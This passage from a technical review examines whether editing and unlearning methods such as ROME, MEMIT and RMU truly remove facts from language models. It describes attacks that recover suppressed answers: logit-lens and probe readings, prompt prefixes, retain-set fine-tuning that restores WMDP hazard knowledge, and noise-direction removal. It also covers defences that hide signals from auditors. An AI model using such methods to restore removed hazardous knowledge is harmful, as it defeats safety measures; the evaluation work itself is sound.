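Two fine-tuning experiments in the appendix come close to showing how often the attack succeeds when no fact has been edited. The training had almost no effect on the output, so the researchers were in effect attacking an unedited GPT-J. Head Projection found 99% of the CounterFact answers in both experiments, compared with 37% after ROME with Empty Response. The ROME edit therefore changed more than the last few layers. For most of these facts, it also pushed the old answer off the candidate list in the middle of the network.

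How much survived depends on the unknown baseline. The score that Song and colleagues use, which is 0 for a model without the fact and 1 for the original model, shows by how much:

| Assumed baseline | ROME, Empty Response | MEMIT, Empty Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.54 |

If a model that never knew the facts succeeded 30% of the time, little of the ROME result on CounterFact would remain, but MEMIT would still have preserved more than half of what the lens could read. The 89% for MEMIT on zsRE is even harder to explain by guessing, which would have to be extremely accurate. Fact Erasure's 22% could even be lower than the rate for a model that never knew the facts, because this objective can push the answer's probability below that of a plausible guess.

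### Why an early edit can leave the old answer in later layers

ROME changed layer 6, and Head Projection worked best at layers 17 to 21. The edit did not change the weights of the ten layers in between. It acts at the subject's last token, here "Madrid", but "Spain" may reach the end of the prompt by other routes. Other MLPs may also connect Madrid with Spain, or a late MLP may compute the country from the city, as Lv and colleagues describe for capitals.

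Empty Response and Error Injection don't require these other routes to stop working. Suppose the routes have given "Spain" a score of 4 by layer 17, and the signal from the edit doesn't raise "dummy" to a score of 10 until layer 23. The model outputs "dummy", but the lens still ranks "Spain" first at layers 17 to 21. Fact Erasure has to lower the score of "Spain" itself, so the edit is more likely to disturb the routes that produce it.

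In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ask why changing one layer works at all if a model can retrieve a fact in several ways. They argue that the edited MLP writes an unusually strong signal, and that attention in later layers then focuses on this signal at the expense of everything else. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers had an average probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit. *STEAM* (2025) applied the logit lens to edited models and found, consistent with this explanation, that the new answer's probability rises sharply from the middle layers on, whereas the probability of ordinary knowledge builds up gradually.

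To test their explanation, Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask for all edits that sets some entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. They trained it on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested it on others. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the entries made the old answer more probable than the new one for 82% of the unseen edits, compared with 0.2% before. For MEMIT, the figure was 74%. A single mask can't store the answers to facts outside its training set, so the restored answers must come from weights that were already in the edited model. When the researchers also applied the mask during editing, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%.

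This is good evidence that many edits depend on the same few weights. It is less conclusive about whether individual facts survive, because a mask that merely breaks the edit will also make the new answer improbable, and the old answer then easily becomes the more probable of the two. A stricter measure is whether the masked model's top prediction matches the original model's, which it did for 77% of the unseen ROME edits. But the original GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of only 0.045, so it must have given many of them a low probability, and restoring its top prediction often won't mean restoring the fact.

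### Edited models that return to the old answer

If an edit only makes the new answer more likely than the old one, the right context might bring the old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one case, an edit changes the creator of Internet Explorer 10 from Microsoft to IBM. They then put the question "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" in front of the usual prompt. Other prefixes repeat the old answer several times or give a short Wikipedia summary about it.

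With these prefixes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went back to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases after ROME edits and in 37% to 53% after MEMIT edits, depending on the type of prefix. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which a prefix had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method.

They then used the logit lens to find where the old answer comes from, starting at the subject's last token, where ROME and MEMIT make their change. Adding a prefix lowered the new answer's probability there, most clearly between layers 5 and 15, but the old answer still ranked below the new one in the early layers. So the prefix interfered with the edit at this position without bringing back much of the old fact.

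The results differed at the last token of the prompt. Xie and colleagues compared the lens's readings of each module's input and output there. MLPs lowered the probability of the old answer, while a few attention modules in late layers, such as layer 27 of 32, raised it considerably. To test whether these modules affected the model's answer, they switched off the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) whose output gave the old answer a lens probability above 10%. In the model edited with ROME, this reduced the old answer's output probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The results for MEMIT were similar. These heads therefore account for part of the effect, but the old answer remained more probable than the new one.

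This fits Patil and colleagues' finding that the old answer is weak at the edited position in the early layers and readable at the end of the prompt in much later layers. But all three kinds of prefix contain the old answer, which weakens the experiment as evidence that the fact survived. If "Apple" appears ten times in the prompt before the question of who employs Tim Cook, a model could answer "Apple" by copying it, even if its training data never mentioned Tim Cook. Attention heads routinely copy earlier words, and heads that copy "Apple" would look just like heads that recall it.

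Xie and colleagues also split the heads' output matrices into separate directions and selected those that contributed most to the old answer. For one head, the lens then ranked the old answer among its top five tokens for 64% of the facts, and the new answer for only 5%. Removing such directions lowered the old answer's probability. But a head needs these directions to write the word "Apple" for any reason, so their presence doesn't show that the model still stores the old fact. A better test would name a third company in the prefix, such as Oracle for Internet Explorer, and check whether the model answers "Oracle" as often as "Microsoft". The difference between the two rates would measure how much of the old fact remains.

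Copying may also explain an apparent disagreement between this study and the previous one. Holmov and colleagues argue that the MLPs continue to encode the original fact and that attention in later layers suppresses it. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, late attention restores the old answer and the MLPs counteract it. Only Xie and colleagues included the old answer in the prompt, where attention could copy it.

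A prefix can also recover the original answer without containing it. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which don't correspond to any words, on 1,000 edited facts. They put the same prefix in front of prompts about 1,000 other edited facts, without changing the model's weights. With this prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of these facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. For MEMIT edits, the match rate was 79% on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and 84% on Llama-3-8B. A prefix of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a chatbot, recovered 49%.

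These figures don't have the problem of the 20 candidates, because only the top prediction counts. The prefix could have learned which answers are common in CounterFact, but that alone would be unlikely to reproduce the original model's exact prediction four times out of five. As with the mask, that prediction isn't always the correct fact. Baser and colleagues also found that a learned prefix raised factual recall in unedited models by 54% relative to ordinary prompts, so only part of the prefix's effect comes from undoing the edit, and the rest is a general improvement in recall.

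### Defences that train against the lens

If the lens can find a deleted answer, one response is to make the edit remove it from the lens's readings as well. Patil and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their Head Projection defence adds a penalty for every layer in a chosen set at which the answer is still near the top:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \max\left(0,\; D^{(l)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(l)}_{k} + m\right)$$

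$D^{(l)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's lens probability at layer $l$, $D^{(l)}_{k}$ is that of the $k$-th-ranked token, and $m$ is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once the answer's probability is at least $m$ below the $k$-th token's. Their Max-Entropy defence instead makes the lens's whole distribution at each layer as flat as possible, so that no token stands out. For GPT-J, both defences covered layers 8, 9 and 16 onwards, but the edit still changed only the MLPs that ROME or MEMIT normally changes.

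With ROME on CounterFact, the Max-Entropy defence reduced the Head Projection attack's success to 1.7% and the Probability Delta attack's to 2.4%. The Head Projection defence did nearly as well against the attack it was designed for (4.4%), but Probability Delta still recovered 20% of the answers, and 57% on zsRE. An answer can stay out of the top few tokens and still be detectable from how its probability changes between layers. Both defences were much less effective with MEMIT, where the Head Projection attack still recovered 34% of the CounterFact answers and 40% of the zsRE answers under Max-Entropy.

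Later work has made the attacks harder to evade. *REVS* (2024) counts a fact as extracted if it appears at any layer, and includes the lowest-ranked tokens as candidates along with the highest. This is sensible because an edit that pushes an answer to the very bottom makes it easy to find there. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) adds a version of Probability Delta based on changes in the rate of change. But a broader search is also more likely to include the answer by chance. Taking the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens at each of GPT-J's 28 layers would give up to 1,120 candidates.

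A low score after such a defence is weaker evidence of removal than the same score without it. The edit trained the model to score low on this particular reading method, and the model could do that by moving the answer into directions the logit lens can't read. The flat distribution is also suspicious, because a model that had never learned where the university is would still give higher probability to the names of countries and cities than to other words.

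Patil and colleagues' third attack doesn't use the lens. It rewords the prompt in four ways and samples five answers to each, which again gives 20 candidates. After a ROME edit with Max-Entropy on CounterFact, this attack succeeded 28% of the time, about the same as the 29% after Empty Response without any defence. On the effectively unedited model it succeeded 76% of the time. There is no baseline, so some of the 28% may again be guessing. But the defence reduced the lens's success rate from 37% to 1.7% and hardly changed the rewording attack's, so most of that reduction can't have come from removing the fact.

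Adding paraphrases to the edit didn't solve the problem either, because it protected only against those exact paraphrases. Stronger edits made rephrased prompts less successful, but they also reduced the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points on related facts it was supposed to keep.

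## Do probes find facts that fine-tuned models no longer state?

After fine-tuning, probes usually still find information related to a fact, but often not the fact itself. A probe can only return one of the labels it learned, so what high accuracy shows depends on those labels. In an experiment on athletes, the label was the answer itself, one of three sports. In one on Harry Potter trivia, it was the correct one of two options. Probes on code models only separated outdated library calls from current ones. Probes on memorised passages only showed whether the model had memorised a text, so they could be perfectly accurate without revealing any of its words.

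### Harry Potter trivia

Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter, then had GPT-4 rate how much knowledge of the books the model showed when continuing a passage. The model's score, called Familiarity, was 77% lower than Llama-2's. But Lynch and colleagues point out that the training taught the model to avoid words specific to Harry Potter, which lowers the score whether or not the knowledge is gone.

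They therefore used GPT-4 to write 1,239 two-option trivia questions, which the model answers with "A" or "B". The wrong option is plausible and related to the books in the hard version, and less so in the easy version.

For each layer of both models, Lynch and colleagues trained a linear probe and a contrast-consistent probe on the hidden state at the last token. For the contrast-consistent probes, they used the correct answers only after training, to decide which side meant "correct". The paper plots accuracy by layer and describes the differences in words:

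| Probe | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | About equal in the two models, and clearly above Llama-2's own answers | Slightly lower in the unlearned model, but above Llama-2's own answers in both |
| Contrast-consistent | Similar at the best layers, but much lower at some layers of the unlearned model | Barely as good as each model's own answers, and erratic across layers |

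With labels, the unlearned model's curve is no lower on easy questions and a little lower on hard ones. This is fair evidence that most of the knowledge survived, but weak evidence that it survived only in the middle layers. When asked the same two-option questions directly, the unlearned model did nearly as well as Llama-2, and it did better on questions that called for a short written answer. The fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model continues a story, which can be seen without a probe.

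It is also odd that the linear probes beat Llama-2's own answers. Llama-2 may encode more than it can express as "A" or "B", or the probes may have learned part of the task from their training labels. On easy questions, a probe could do well by choosing whichever option sounds more like Harry Potter. That would also explain why a gap between the models appears only on the hard questions, where both options sound right.

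Lynch and colleagues don't describe any test with shuffled labels or on a model not trained on the books. Either test would have helped to decide this. Their contrast-consistent probes can't learn answers from labels, which makes the result on easy questions more convincing. But these probes were also the unstable ones, and Lynch and colleagues suspect that at some layers the probes found a different feature, a failure that Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated.

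### Athletes and their sports

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes from a list of 1,567 who play basketball, baseball or American football. Strictly speaking this is editing, since the model learns a new answer, but it uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of ROME or MEMIT. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the sport from the hidden states of unedited athletes, so its training data excluded the labels of the target facts. They then applied it to the edited athletes.

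The probe can't have memorised the edited athletes' sports, because those athletes weren't in its training data. It is hard to guess an athlete's sport from their name, so the Madrid problem is much smaller here than for cities and countries. The new sport is also one of the three options, so the probe shows whether a layer encodes the old answer or the new one.

The experiment compares ways of choosing which weights to train. One is to train the MLPs that look up the fact. Guo and colleagues located these by finding where a probe's accuracy on the unedited model rises fastest, which was at layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Another is to train the components that most affect the model's answer. The researchers found these with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and tests which components restore the answer, and with attribution patching, a faster approximation.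 Both methods mostly selected later layers, although causal tracing also picked some early MLPs, especially in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers trained the same number of weights with each of these approaches, and also trained the whole model for comparison.

On the training prompt, all these models were about equally good at giving the new sport, but their hidden states differed. In the models edited by output tracing, the probe predicted the original sport for almost 100% of the edited athletes at its best early layer. In those edited by attribution patching, the figure stayed at 100% across many layers. In the models with edited lookup MLPs, the share of athletes for whom the probe predicted the original sport mostly fell steadily towards 0 through the layers, while the share for the new sport rose towards 100%. These percentages are averages over the three models. In Gemma-2-9B, training the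 whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of MLPs worked about as well as training the lookup MLPs.

The result of almost 100% follows from the choice of layers to fine-tune. The hidden state after layer 5 depends only on the weights up to that layer. If fine-tuning changes only layers from 15 onwards, layer 5 computes exactly what it did before, and a probe there has to find the old sport. This is still real persistence, and about the clearest case there is, because the weights that encode the fact have not changed. But it is weak evidence of what unrestricted fine-tuning would do.

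The low figure for the lookup MLPs also needs careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues used probes to choose those layers, so probes are not an independent test of the edit. Random guessing would pick the original sport about a third of the time, so 0% means that the hidden state points to the new sport, but it doesn't show that all trace of the old one is gone. Suppose an edit changes a football player's sport to baseball. If the probe still ranked football above basketball for most such players, some of the original fact would remain, but accuracy wouldn't show this because it counts only the probe's first choice.

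In a separate experiment that didn't use probes, Guo and colleagues made the model unlearn the sport of every basketball player by lowering the probability of "basketball", without teaching it another answer. They then asked the model for each player's sport, using both the original prompt and a multiple-choice question with four options. The table shows how often the model still answered "basketball".

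| Trained weights | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11% |

After attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" in the format it was trained on but usually did in another. This agrees with the probes, which found the old sport intact in the early layers of such models. However, training the whole model also reduced the multiple-choice figure below the 25% expected from guessing. Output tracing differs greatly from the other methods, while choosing the lookup MLPs adds fairly little benefit.

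### Deprecated library calls

Developers of programming libraries mark old functions as deprecated when programmers should stop using them. For example, `concat` replaced `append` in pandas, a Python library for tables. A code model trained on years of public programs will keep suggesting `append`, so developers may want it to unlearn the old call.

*Suppression is not Deletion* introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has six kinds of test, from direct prompting to a linear probe at every layer. It covers four unlearning recipes on code models with about 7 billion parameters, quantized so that their weights were stored at lower precision. The recipes are plain supervised fine-tuning; gradient ascent with a term that protects the retain set; ReLearn, which trains on substitute answers; and changing the weights along a task vector, a direction in weight space associated with the unwanted behaviour.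 At every checkpoint of every recipe, the probes separated deprecated from current usage about as well as they did in the base model.

The probe here recovers a category of code, not a function's name or how to use it. If the code it reads already contains the call, the word `append` may be enough to identify the category, even in a model that has never learned that `append` is out of date. The unlearned model's match with the base model shows that unlearning didn't weaken the distinction, but not that the distinction came from the knowledge the recipes were supposed to remove. Testing that would require a model whose training data never included the deprecated calls.

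It also isn't clear that unlearning should remove the distinction between deprecated and current calls. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) defines the goal for deprecated code as reducing $P(y_d \mid x)$, the probability of a completion $y_d$ with the deprecated call given the surrounding code $x$, ideally to zero. Suppressing the output is enough to meet that goal, and a model that reliably avoids old calls may need to tell them from new ones. A small amount of fine-tuning made the models produce the deprecated calls again, in two model families and for two libraries, which is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

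### A sign that a text was memorised

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, instead ask whether hidden states show that the model has memorised a passage. Most of their tests use Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. It recites the opening of the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies free software, almost word for word.

A probe can easily separate one licence from one paraphrase by the words they contain, so Rupa and Andy test it on texts that it has not seen. They take seven or eight texts to which the model gives a high probability, mostly licences and other boilerplate, and write a paraphrase of each in the same style. They put 24 neutral phrases in front of every text, one at a time, to vary the hidden states. A linear probe then learns to separate memorised texts from paraphrases on all pairs but one, and they test it on the remaining pair. To find out how easily a probe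 can separate any two similar texts, they repeat this with the paraphrases and a second set of paraphrases. Their score for the layer at depth $d$ is the difference in accuracy:

$$g_d = \text{Acc}_d(\text{memorised, paraphrase}) - \text{Acc}_d(\text{paraphrase, second paraphrase})$$

After the last layer of Pythia-70M, the two accuracies were 99.2% and 45.5%, a gap of 54 percentage points. Averaged over layers, the gap was 35 points in Pythia-70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral-7B. With shuffled labels, the probe did about as well as guessing.

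The second set of paraphrases is a clever control, but it can miss ways in which both sets differ from the original text. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", while both of its paraphrases start by denying permission. If other pairs follow the same pattern, a probe could score well by separating granting from refusing, without detecting memorisation.

In a control using a Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing, the average gap was still 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same texts. More than half of the average gap therefore doesn't depend on training. The two models differ more in the last layer, where the gap was −0.04 with random weights and 0.24 after training.

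The probe's accuracy was only 59% to 73% when the memorised and control texts had matching vocabulary. But it reached 96.5% at layer 3 on 30 documents from Pythia's own training data, where the controls were other real documents instead of paraphrases. The model reproduced 98% of the tokens in the memorised documents and 35% in the controls. Nearly all of these documents came from the code-sharing site GitHub. Together, the control tests make it likely that the probe detects memorisation to some extent, though less cleanly than the highest figures suggest.

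Rupa and Andy then applied four unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. The second column of the table shows how far the log-probability of the memorised texts fell, in natural-log units per token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts other text.

| Method | Fall in log-probability | Perplexity | Probe accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 92.9% |
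| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 92.9% |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 85.7% |
| "I don't know" training | 1.05 | 241 | 92.9% |

Probe accuracy barely changes, but only the NPO and "I don't know" rows are useful evidence about unlearning. Gradient ascent ruined the model. RMU hardly lowered the probability of the memorised texts, so its row can't show what RMU leaves behind when it works. The WMDP paper tested that with its own probes. NPO made the texts practically impossible to produce but considerably worsened the model's performance on everything else, while "I don't know" training reduced each token's probability to about a third.

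The probe scores are also very coarse. They are consistent with a test on seven memorised texts and seven controls, in which 92.9% is 13 out of 14 and 85.7% is 12 out of 14. Rupa and Andy use the same correction as Burns and colleagues, counting an accuracy $a$ below 50% as $1-a$, which raises the score for guessing. When they shuffled the labels 200 times and took the best corrected score from layers 2 to 6, the 95th percentile was 92.9%, the same as in the table. The 95th percentile for the last layer alone can't be higher and is probably lower, so the scores may well be above chance. But they are too coarse to show whether unlearning weakened the signal. The table also leaves out the comparison with a second set of paraphrases.

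The correction matters for probe-geometry alignment, the method the paper is named after, which fine-tunes the model so that memorised texts and their controls no longer differ along the direction the probe uses. In Pythia-70M, this lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 3.25 per token with little damage to other text, and a new probe at the last layer then classified every text wrongly. The two groups were still perfectly separable, since reversing the probe's answers gave 100% accuracy, but an auditor who saw only the original 0% might conclude that the signal was gone.

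The defence was also specific to the token position it was trained on. It changed the hidden state at the last token, but when Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens, the best of eight types of classifier reached 97.9%. Patil and colleagues' defences against the logit lens have the same weakness.

Even a perfect probe score would not mean that the text is still in the model. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 4 of the original Pythia-70M. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the texts, and their log-probability dropped by at most 0.12 per token. The model evidently doesn't need this direction to produce them. Rupa and Andy rightly conclude that tests of the output miss something that the hidden states still contain. But the same result implies that a method could erase a text completely and leave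 the direction in place. Showing that the words survived requires a method that produces them, such as the trained decoder of Reisizadeh and colleagues.

### Comparison with a model that never memorised

The best-controlled result comes from a much smaller model. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 parameters to complete nine prefixes with fixed continuations, and added nine control prefixes. They also trained a clean model of the same design, which serves as a retain model. It saw all 18 prefixes with a new random continuation every time, so it had no fixed continuations to memorise.

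They then tried to remove the memorised continuations with MEMIT and, separately, with distillation, which trains the memorising model to imitate the clean model's output probabilities. In the table, recall is the probability of the memorised continuation, and the remaining columns show the probe's accuracy at telling the memorised prefixes from the controls.

| Model | Recall | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
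|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98% | 73.9% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% |
| After MEMIT | 0.008% | 73.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| After distillation | 0.003% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Clean model | 0.0007% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 53.3% |

Distillation gave the model almost the same outputs as the clean one, and its perplexity stayed at about 1.40. Yet the probe at layer 3 was right 92% of the time, compared with 59% in the clean model. This result scores 0.81 on Song and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. The wording of the prefixes can't explain the difference, because both models were given the same prefixes. By the strict definition, distillation does not count as removal here, even though it trained the model directly on the outputs of a model trained without the data.

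This comparison gives stronger evidence than the others, but for a narrower claim. The probe shows that a prefix once had a fixed continuation, but not what that continuation was. The model is also tiny, and its text uses only 43 different characters. Rupa and Andy ran all the fine-tuning methods from the Pythia table, plus SimNPO, on a similar small model that had memorised a single secret, and the probe scored 100% after each. Those scores mean little, because with only one memorised example a probe can just learn to recognise that example.

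Facts that a model learned through fine-tuning may not leave this sign. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new secret, then applied a probe trained on passages the model had memorised in pretraining. The probe's accuracy on the secret was 50%, or 52% at one layer. With five new secrets, a probe trained on four and tested on the fifth reached 51%, while a probe on two sets of decoys reached 68%. Benchmarks like TOFU also teach their facts through fine-tuning, so if a probe finds nothing in a TOFU model, the sign may have been absent even before unlearning.

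## What do the readings show when unlearning changes the middle layers directly?

After RMU, the logit lens and linear probes detect almost none of the unlearned knowledge at any layer. This is the clearest exception to the pattern in which deleted answers stay readable in the middle layers, and it is expected because RMU trains the hidden states of a middle layer directly. But it is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples from the retain set and restored most of what it had lost.

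### How RMU works

RMU comes from the 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP questions. Its loss adds a term for the forget set to a term for the retain set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at a chosen layer of the model being trained, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the corresponding state in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$.

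Before training, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. At each step, it runs a forget text through the model up to the chosen layer and measures how far each token's hidden state is from the target $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the target's length. It then runs a retain text through both the model being trained and the original, and measures how far apart their hidden states are. It adjusts the trained model's weights to reduce the total of the two measurements, with $\alpha$ setting how much the retain text counts. In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}150$.

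The loss does not depend on an answer. In the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the chosen layer is 7 (counting from 0), and training changes only layers 5, 6 and 7, leaving the other 29 layers as they were. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) point out in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* that, within those three layers, training changes only the output weights of the MLPs.

If training could bring the first term to zero, every token of every forget text would have the same hidden state after layer 7, and no reading method could then tell one question from another. In practice, Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and that once a prompt contains a hazardous term, RMU distorts the hidden states of all later tokens too. Arditi and Chughtai compared the two models' states on hazardous prompts and saw them diverge sharply at the start of layer 8, where the RMU model's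 states had much larger norms. The RMU model answers such prompts with gibberish, in one case little more than a string of line breaks.

### Near-silence at every layer

The WMDP paper trained linear probes on each layer's hidden states in RMU models, and the probes' accuracy stayed low. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, repeated the test on Zephyr-7B and likewise found no meaningful information after RMU. In the Harry Potter model, by contrast, Lynch and colleagues' probes did nearly as well after unlearning as before.

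Łucki and colleagues instead applied the logit lens after every layer, using the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, and took the highest-scoring of the letters A to D as the answer. They tested the original Zephyr-7B, the published RMU version, and two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO plus a retain term and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO). Here, DPO trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. DPO is ordinary safety training and is not meant to remove knowledge, so that version provides lens readings for a model that has only learned to decline.

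| Model | Its own answers | Logit lens, best layer | Own answers after fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

In the original model, the lens can read correct answers from layer 19 on. In the RMU model, its accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing at every layer. The RMU model's best layer is 1.9 points more accurate than the model's own answers, but the gap is nearly the same in the original model, at 1.8 points, and choosing the best of 32 layers always raises accuracy a little.

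The other two models fall in the order their losses would suggest. Both are trained on the output, and the lens recovers more than the output shows, by 9 points for NPO and 20 for DPO. The paper's text gives 56% for DPO, which disagrees with its table, but either figure is far above RMU's. So if a low lens reading were a sign of removal, RMU would be the most thorough of the three methods and safety training with DPO the least.

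### Knowledge that the lens missed

The last column of the table contradicts that ranking. After ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model had regained 92% of its lost score, more than either of the other models. The score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell by less than two points.

The fine-tuning is very unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The retain set covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material by design, and ten examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. For the RMU model, the examples were ordinary scientific text, so they didn't teach the multiple-choice format either. The answers must have come from weights that RMU had left in place. The WMDP paper had already shown that fine-tuning on the whole forget set restores the knowledge, but that test, unlike Łucki and colleagues', can't distinguish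 recovering the knowledge from learning it again.

The lens can miss an answer that is still in the hidden state, because normalisation shrinks the entries that encode it when the rest of the vector is large. The earlier toy model, with two words and three numbers, shows this once we include normalisation. In models like Zephyr, the normalisation step divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. The state (2, 0, 0) for Madrid becomes (1.73, 0, 0), and the lens gives Spain a probability of 85%. Now suppose that unlearning adds noise of (0, 0, 40). The first entry, which encodes the answer, is still 2, but the normalised state is (0.09, 0, 1.73), and the probability of Spain falls to 52%, close to chance.

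A linear probe should be less affected by this kind of noise. It can learn to give the third entry no weight, and if the noise is the same for every question, it shifts all the probe's scores by a constant that training can correct. But the probes also fail after RMU, which suggests a further effect. The later layers normalise their input too, so on a hazardous prompt they receive little except noise. They may then never carry out the steps that would have written the answer into the residual stream at layer 19. In that case the lens and the probes correctly show that the hidden state doesn't contain the answer, but they don't test whether the weights could still produce it from a cleaner input.

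Every reading method is limited because a hidden state records what the model computed for one prompt, and unlearning can stop that computation without removing the information it uses. For example, Łucki and colleagues altered the hazardous questions so that they mostly did not trigger RMU's switch. On these questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model.

### How much returns when the noise is gone

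Arditi and Chughtai tested the noise explanation by removing the added direction from the RMU model's hidden states. The model became coherent again on hazardous prompts. It regained about 71% of the score it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% on the computer security questions.

They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that remains once the noise is removed. In one example, they asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain antiviral drug. The original model named one, and the RMU model produced gibberish. With the noise removed, the RMU model replied fluently that no such mutation was known. They think training shifts the outputs of certain MLP neurons towards the noise. These neurons used to contribute to the correct answers, and removing the noise wouldn't restore that contribution. They tried to check this but got inconclusive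 results, which is understandable for an informal note on a few days' work.

In later results from Łucki and colleagues, a more thorough version of the same intervention raised the RMU model's biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Its computer security score rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the loss from the original 42.6%. At least on these benchmarks, the 29% and 55% of the losses that the first experiment did not recover therefore seem to reflect a limit of the intervention more than knowledge that RMU had erased.

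Łucki and colleagues used the original model to work out what to remove, but they took only a single average direction per layer from it. That is too little to carry the answers to more than a thousand questions back into the unlearned model. Without the original model, they still raised the biology score to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

RMU can still be useful despite these results. One of the people behind the WMDP paper replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the paper had mainly considered attackers who use a model through a company's interface and can't access its hidden states. The same person also asked whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal. By the definition used here, RMU is an unusual kind of suppression because it takes effect in the middle of the network and a lens can find little in the layers after that point.

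### Output scores and a silent probe that recovered

Jang and colleagues tested a simpler possibility, that a model retains an answer but fails to give it in the requested form. They applied eight unlearning methods to three model families and, for each question, compared the letter the model wrote with whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest score. Accuracy was closely matched between the written and highest-scoring letters across methods, so the researchers conclude that refusals and badly formatted answers were not masking retained knowledge.

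Both measurements use the scores from the model's final layer. The agreement therefore has no bearing on whether an answer is readable further down.

RMU fits their conclusion less well than most of the methods. Only 40% of its answers consisted of a single valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct, well above guessing. Jang and colleagues count badly formatted answers as guesses, which lowers overall accuracy to about 30%. A plausible reason the valid answers beat guessing is that they came mostly from questions with few hazardous keywords, where the switch responded weakly or not at all.

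Their most useful result for interpreting a probe's failure comes from ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method. ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 66.5% to around 30%, and the model gave nearly all its answers in the right format. When irrelevant Hindi text preceded the question, the model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the probes' accuracy rose too. The weights were the same in both cases, so ELM can't have removed the knowledge, even though the probes failed on the plain questions.

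The same filler didn't affect the RMU model, and neither did rephrasing, translation or the other prompts in the study. Jang and colleagues' experiments show that RMU's switch is harder to avoid by accident than ELM's. They take the prompt results, together with the failed probes, as a sign that RMU removes knowledge more robustly, but the fine-tuning results rule that out.

### A more targeted method

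Hu and colleagues' method, FALCON, also changes hidden states but selects its layer and target more carefully. It estimates how much the hidden states for forget and retain texts overlap at each layer, then trains only the layer where they overlap least. Overlap was generally lowest in the early layers of the three models tested. FALCON's target is a direction that avoids the strongest directions in the hidden states, rather than a purely random one. The training also pushes the new states away from the original model's.

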